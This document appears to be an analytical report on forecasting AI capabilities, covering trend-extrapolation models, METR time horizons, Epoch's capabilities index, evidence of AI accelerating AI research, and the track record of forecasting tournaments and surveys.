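*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most developers run out of compute long before the S-shaped curve levels off. It compares that curve with a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for programming and planning, where training was noisier. This is far less than the thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4. The simpler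 formula must eventually fail, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses to answer, even without further training. Krajewski and colleagues studied the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem succeeds. The negative logarithm of this chance fell as a power of k, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. They fitted a formula to results with up to 32 attempts and predicted results for more attempts and larger models with an average error of 2.8 points. Such a forecast has to state the number of attempts, and extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is correct.

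The formula does not cover models that reason for longer before giving a single answer. Longer reasoning can change a score by far more than the errors in these forecasts. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, a higher effort setting alone raised one model's score by almost 29 points.

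## Extrapolating trends across released models

A scaling law can predict how a planned model will perform, but not when anyone will build it. Forecasters who want a date usually plot the scores of released models against their release dates and extend the line. The slope of that line reflects everything that changed over those years, including budgets, data and training methods. The method needs only public scores, but there is no guarantee that the trend will continue. The record of other technologies gives some idea of how large the errors are likely to be.

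### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and treated each as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost or performance, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

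Here μ is the average change per period, called the drift, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. A shock in one period shifts every later value, because the next change starts from the new level. With an ordinary trend line, values return to the line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

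To forecast τ periods ahead, they took the average change over the last m periods and extended it from the latest value. The shocks still to come add σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and extending it over τ periods adds σ²τ²/m. So

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

If the forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same data, the expected squared error relative to the estimated σ² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for 5 periods of data and about 1.1 for 24.

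Suppose an ability doubles every 4 months on average, the monthly noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the forecaster has 24 months of data. The variance of the forecast a year ahead is 0.25 × (12 + 144/24) = 4.5, so the forecast is 3 ± 2.1 doublings. The one-standard-deviation range is a 1.8-fold to 35-fold improvement.

| Months ahead | Expected doublings | Standard deviation | Share of variance from the unknown drift |
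|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 12 | 3 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 24 | 6 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 48 | 12 | 6.0 | 67% |

More data would reduce only the part of the error that comes from estimating the drift. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still be off by about 1.7 doublings after a year, and no one who knows only the past scores can reduce that remaining error. Someone inside a company who has seen the next model might foresee some of the shocks.

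Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes and reached up to 20 years ahead. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. In the illustration, a correlation of 0.4 between one month's change and the next would raise the standard deviation after a year from 2.1 doublings to 2.8.

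Some trends changed direction during the period, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. For solar panels, whose cost had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, the method gave only a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013. However, Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped those that weren't, such as nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would improve, so the test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it was.

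Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. In natural logarithms, the yearly noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For something that doubles every 4 months, this gives yearly noise of 2.3 doublings, somewhat more than the 1.7 in the illustration. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, since the fastest-improving technology in it, DNA sequencing, improved at less than half that rate.

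*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on calendar time with forecasts based on cumulative production, the total amount of a product that companies have made. The two kinds usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing cumulative production did not improve the forecasts much.

### The time horizon since 2019

The best-known trend of this kind in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. Later models beat that trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Estimates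 based only on recent models are now about 4 months.

Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every 7 months and about 48-fold if it doubles every 4.3 months.

Results from November 2025 to November 2026 allow a rough check on the two rates, though METR changed its tasks during that year. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every 4.3 months would give about 35 hours after one year. By November 2026, recent models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, which is much closer to the faster trend.

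The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler varied how the human times were calculated, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. Even a 2.3-fold error, the largest ErnestScribbler considered, would change the date of a future milestone by only about five months at the recent pace. The doubling time would be wrong if the error varied with task length, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

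Measuring tasks by how long they take people could also distort the slope. Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so a modest gain in ability could have produced much of the growth in those years. This distortion cannot explain why growth remained fast afterwards.

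METR's estimates also vary from model to model partly because of measurement error, which does not accumulate over time as real shocks do. Putting all of this variation into the random-walk formula would therefore make the forecast range for distant dates too wide, while fitting a fixed line through the points would probably make it too narrow.

### Epoch's index and the break in 2024

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and by 6 points a year among other models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the pace increased in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that the growth of METR's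 time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024. A forecaster who extended the old trend of 8 points a year would have predicted a score of about 145 for the best model of June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That 17-point underestimate is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The random-walk formula assumes a constant drift, so it leaves out this kind of error. If the drift changes by 7 points a year, the forecast is off by 7 points after one year and 14 after two, on top of the ordinary noise. Farmer and Lafond point out that if the drift keeps changing, the squared error can grow faster than the square of the time.

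Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent acceleration was real. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, to four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test was each curve's prediction error over the next six months.

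Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate. A single straight line was best for the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in the trend.

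A forecaster could not have predicted the break from the scores, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a line to. Someone who knew that companies were about to spend heavily on reinforcement learning could have expected faster progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but would have had to guess how much faster.

### Four curves through the same data

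Even with the recent data, forecasters cannot tell what kind of curve the time horizon is following. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, makes this clear. METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The reanalysis estimates everything together, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who take tests of varying difficulty:

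P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's method treats tasks of the same length as equally hard.

Ability then follows one of four curves over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic makes growth accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) almost equally well. They had nearly the same Brier scores and predicted results left out of the fit about equally well.

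| Curve for ability | Mean date of a one-month horizon (95% range) | Mean date of a 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
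| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. This takes almost four years on the straight line, at the reanalysis's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling, and about two years on the quadratic. The mean dates on the two curves are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months for the 125-year horizon.

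The date ranges in the table are too narrow to use as forecasts because each assumes that one curve is correct and will stay correct. The reanalysis also treats the human times as exact. The random-walk illustration, which has a similar doubling time, gives an error of about 8.5 doublings in either direction six years ahead, or nearly three years of progress.

Forecasters therefore have to choose a curve mostly on other grounds, such as whether they expect AI to speed up research. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data barely changed the estimated date from the one assumed at the start.

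Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that over the whole period only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit well. When the author added the older models, the four curves again fitted about equally well. Because all four are smooth, none fitted the 2024 change of pace well. The author preferred to leave out the older results, which may be a poor guide to growth after that change.

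The curves will separate as models improve, but the newest results, which would show this first, are also the least certain.

### The dispute over 80% success

The original version of the reanalysis also argued that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can mean either the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length (the "typical" horizon) or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of all tasks of that length (the "marginal" horizon).

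Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty. If half of the one-hour tasks are much easier than average and half are much harder, it might solve 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 58%. Its typical 80% horizon is then an hour, but its marginal 80% horizon is shorter. At 50% success, the gain on easier tasks and the loss on harder ones cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

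People who want to know how often a model will succeed on their own tasks need the marginal horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The reanalysis put the typical horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at less than one minute.

Kwa replied that METR's method was closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits its curve to all attempts at both hard and easy tasks of each length. For the latest model in the comparison, METR's figure was 42 minutes, between the reanalysis's typical figure of about 110 minutes and its marginal figure of about 5. The reanalysis's author withdrew the claim that METR measured the typical horizon, but argued that METR's figure did not match the marginal one either.

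A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition was right, but had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks no person had completed, for which METR had to make rough estimates of the time. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. The reanalysis treated errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon, while the statistician's model handled those errors separately.

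This disagreement affects estimates of what a model can do reliably today more than it affects forecast dates. In the reanalysis, the marginal definition delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months with a straight line, from December 2032 to August 2034, and by 10 months with a quadratic. The choice of curve matters more, since the two curves' forecasts are still 44 months apart under the marginal definition.

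### AI systems that speed up AI research

The pace may now be changing again, because AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes evidence that newer models speed up software developers, unlike models from early 2025. METR could no longer measure the speedup well, and its experiment probably understated it, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

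METR examined the effect at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen people and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

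Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

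METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Forecasts depend heavily on whether there was a one-off jump or a lasting increase in pace. After a one-off jump, Epoch's index would go back to rising 14 points a year and gain 28 points in two years. If the pace had doubled, it would gain 56 points over the same period.

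### Whether feedback makes progress less predictable

If research simply goes twice as fast from now on, the old trend continues, but each doubling takes half as long. The date of a milestone then becomes easier to predict. In the random-walk illustration, reaching a level 12 doublings away takes 48 months, with an error of 6 doublings, or about 24 months of progress. At twice the pace, with the same noise per doubling, it takes 24 months, and an error of 6 doublings is only about 12 months. But the ability of the best model one year from now becomes harder to predict, because twice as much progress happens in that year.

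The outcome is far less predictable if the acceleration compounds, so that better models speed up research, which produces better models still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. To see how sensitive such forecasts are, suppose that progress starts at 3 doublings a year and that each doubling raises the pace by a fixed percentage:

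| Rise in pace with each doubling | Doublings in the first year | Years to reach 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 1.8 |

After a year, the four cases differ by at most 1.3 doublings, which is less than the ordinary noise of 2.1 in the earlier illustration. A forecaster could not reliably tell them apart from one year of scores, yet the time to reach 30 doublings ranges from under two years to ten. The straight line and the quadratic were hard to tell apart in the same way, but these cases also specify a cause, which is how much AI speeds up research. Measuring that speedup directly could reduce the uncertainty well before the trend itself does, so the redacted evidence would be valuable to forecasters.

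Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises as fast as AI's contribution to research, the two effects cancel out and growth stays exponential. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The case for a slowdown

Limits on compute are the main reason to expect slower growth. In a forum comment, Popst argues that the acceleration may be temporary because companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. In Popst's view, AI began helping researchers write code at least 18 months after the rise in Epoch's index began, so AI research assistants cannot have caused the original break.

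Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows fivefold a year. The company can increase compute for reinforcement learning 50-fold a year for two years, but by then reinforcement learning uses all the training compute and can grow only fivefold a year. If each tenfold increase in this compute brings the same gain, progress from reinforcement learning slows by nearly 60%. The slowdown could come sooner, because pretraining also needs some of the compute.

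The recent figures fit this explanation reasonably well. With a doubling time of 7 months, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than the estimated growth in training compute. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, it grows 6.9-fold a year, which is faster, so something other than the total amount of compute must have contributed. That could be a shift of spending towards reinforcement learning, which would run out, or a steady supply of better methods, which might not.

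Compute also limits how much AI can speed up research. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, AI that did all the other work instantly would only double the project's speed. This limit isn't fixed, because AI could design better experiments or find methods that need less compute. Companies could also buy more chips, but increasing training compute fivefold every year quickly gets expensive, since training would use 625 times as much compute after four years.

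No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR's update that month found continued exponential growth in some abilities, mainly on tasks that a computer can check. Models still lagged on tasks that needed judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the programming trend to research as a whole assumes that this gap will close, but the time-horizon trend provides no evidence on whether it will.

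## How well human forecasters have done

Forecasters must judge whether a trend will continue, speed up or level off. Since 2018, tournaments and surveys have asked thousands of people for numerical forecasts of AI progress, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of society's response to AI were often too high.

### The first tournaments

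Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, held a tournament on AI research from December 2018 to December 2019. Participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the questions that had answers by then. That is clearly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but it may not have taken much skill. If four fifths of the answers were no, a forecaster who said 20% every time would have scored 0.16.

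Metaculus later ran 111 questions, with prize money, for the foundation Open Philanthropy (2023). By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Some of the computing questions had little to do with AI because they concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. On average, the forecasts were only slightly better than chance, and those for about two years ahead were no worse than those for less than one.

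The largest early miss was in mathematics. In August 2021, Steinhardt began collecting forecasts from the platform Hypermind for MATH, a set of competition problems (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. Nearly all of the rise came from one model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. Forecasts for the following year were much better. Steinhardt's own were close to the results on both MATH and MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd's were slightly closer. However, Steinhardt warns that two benchmarks are very little evidence.

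### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including those from AI. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting mainly geopolitical events. Participants also tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results:

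| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Experts did better on all four, although the two groups were almost equally accurate over the whole set of questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. A good general forecasting record apparently did not help much with AI. Some superforecasters had also started from badly outdated expectations. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, only about five points above what Minerva had achieved by July 2022.

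Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both, so this result doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad result.

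### A year of close forecasts

The AI Digest survey collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI published the results:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
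|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

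On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code a model is given to improve, and 1 is a level set by human experts.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck, because it combined one group's forecasts that were too low with another's that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement forecast scores that were somewhat too high.

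On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest their models were dangerous. Others pointed to how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected fast progress because developers trained their models for this kind of work. Epoch AI found most of their reasons sound and could not fully explain why scores stopped at 81%.

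Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it about 81% of the time on average, so the forecasters who gave them had a realistic idea of how uncertain they were, even when their best guesses missed. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, their median forecast would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and the median forecast implied 3.4-fold.

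### The panel that fell behind again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

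Forecasters also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but models had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, made in April and May 2026. The panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median.

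The panel's medians match what someone would get by extending the average trend since 2019 and ignoring the acceleration since 2024, though the panel probably didn't do this calculation. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, the average since 2019, 1.5 hours in late April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every 4.3 months, the recent pace, the result is about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's prediction of 6 hours.

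Panel members have changed their minds only slightly. Over nine months, experts raised their average forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological impact, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody can have a track record on that question and recommends scoring forecasters on milestones six to 24 months away.

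### Mathematics

Forecasters made their worst errors about mathematical research. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

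AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was found with AI in November. The question was settled in less than two years, nearly three decades before the researchers' median forecast.

Later forecasts were closer but still far too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Assuming a constant annual chance over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027, expecting a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to do research that needs a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who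 predicted the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

By the spring of 2026, people close to the work could forecast progress better. AI had just disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) expected no plateau and predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as having been easy all along. That forecast came true within six months.

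It is still hard to tell which problems AI will solve next. FrontierMath includes 49 open research problems, which mathematicians graded by importance before anyone solved them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI alone had solved five and people working with AI had solved another five. These included two of the nine problems in the top two grades (22%) and eight of the 40 in the bottom two (20%). Importance was therefore not an obvious guide to how hard a problem was for AI, though ten solved problems are too few to rule out a real difference.

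*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly resolved. These numbers don't measure AI's success rate, because researchers are more likely to write a paper about a problem they have solved. But some of the solved problems had been open since the 1940s and 1960s.

### A scenario that reality trailed

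*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes in detail how AI might automate programming and then research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. It was unusually easy to check because it gave specific dates for many of its predictions.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

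The overall grade depended on how the team combined the results. It averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which it considered less central to the pace of AI progress than other areas. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%. The result for time horizons also depended on which version of the forecast the team used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but 66% as fast as in the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

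*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The team had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, so the two grades cover different questions and not all of the increase means that AI caught up.

Slower progress than the scenario described isn't strong evidence that its writers were biased. Todd notes that the scenario described the path they thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. For example, Eli Lifland, one of the team, had a median of 2030 for an AI better than the best human programmers, while the scenario has one arriving in March 2027.

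AI company leaders were also too optimistic, but less so than their critics thought. Todd estimates that the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Social and economic effects

Forecasts about society missed in both directions. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. The largest error that the *AI 2027* team reported in August was also about public attention. In the team's scenario, China's government combined the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had not happened.

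Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, also predicted technical progress better than social effects in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including the progression from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. The surge in AI propaganda was smaller than Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological systems. Nardo argues that social questions like these will matter more as governments respond to AI, and that nobody can answer them by extrapolating a trend.

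However, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed by July. Most panel members thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

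Forecasts about dangerous capabilities were also mixed. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. Many respondents had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people without expert knowledge of biology.

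### Why the forecasts were wrong

Several forecasts, including the panel's for the time horizon, missed because the forecasters neglected the recent, faster trend. Even people who noticed the acceleration often hedged. Todd's early forecasts were roughly halfway between the old pace and the new one. In January 2026, Cotra similarly started from the long-run trend, which implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of the year, and raised the figure to 24 hours in case the pace had changed (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February.

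This hedging was reasonable when the faster trend was new, because the trend might have been temporary. By spring 2026 there was much less reason to hedge.

Todd also admits that he misread low scores. If a score doubles in each period, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who assumes it rises by two points each period would expect 12% after 10%, instead of 20%. This mistake makes early progress on a hard benchmark look unimportant, when it is most useful as a warning.

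Misjudged difficulty seems to have mattered most for mathematics and cybersecurity. Forecasters judged tasks by how hard they are for people, which is a poor guide to how hard they are for AI and can make forecasts too high or too low. Epoch AI's analyst had considered 75% a plausible FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. Models reached only 40.7%, and the levels did not separate the problems they could solve from those they could not.

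Some apparent forecasting errors came from how the questions were worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Those are close to the same event, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from how people respond to the two descriptions rather than from what they know about AI.

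Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast means. LEAP once presented its results as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but panel members had predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A person could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and still think it had almost no chance of being right. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

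The rules for settling a question can matter as much. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts a proof only if an AI system found it independently and a peer-reviewed journal published it. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. These rules exclude joint work with people and add the wait for publication, so they could account for part of the error if the forecast proves several years too late. For MATH, Steinhardt's rules banned calculators. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a system that could run programs scored 84.3%, compared with 69.6% for the best result under the rules.

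Randomness must also have played a part, for example in which company released a model just before a deadline, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause. Prieto looked at the largest Metaculus misses and found none in which a surprising paper had appeared only a day before the question closed.

### Bias or bad luck

Irreducible error has no preferred direction. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will see about half of the results come in above the median forecast and half below it. If most results keep coming in above, the forecaster could do better simply by raising the forecasts, so part of the error was avoidable. For numerical forecasts, the average squared error splits into two parts:

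average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a group's forecasts of benchmark scores are 10 points too low on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The typical error is √(100 + 64), or about 12.8 points. Adding 10 points to every forecast reduces it to 8. This correction works only if the bias continues, but the group doesn't need to understand why its forecasts were too low.

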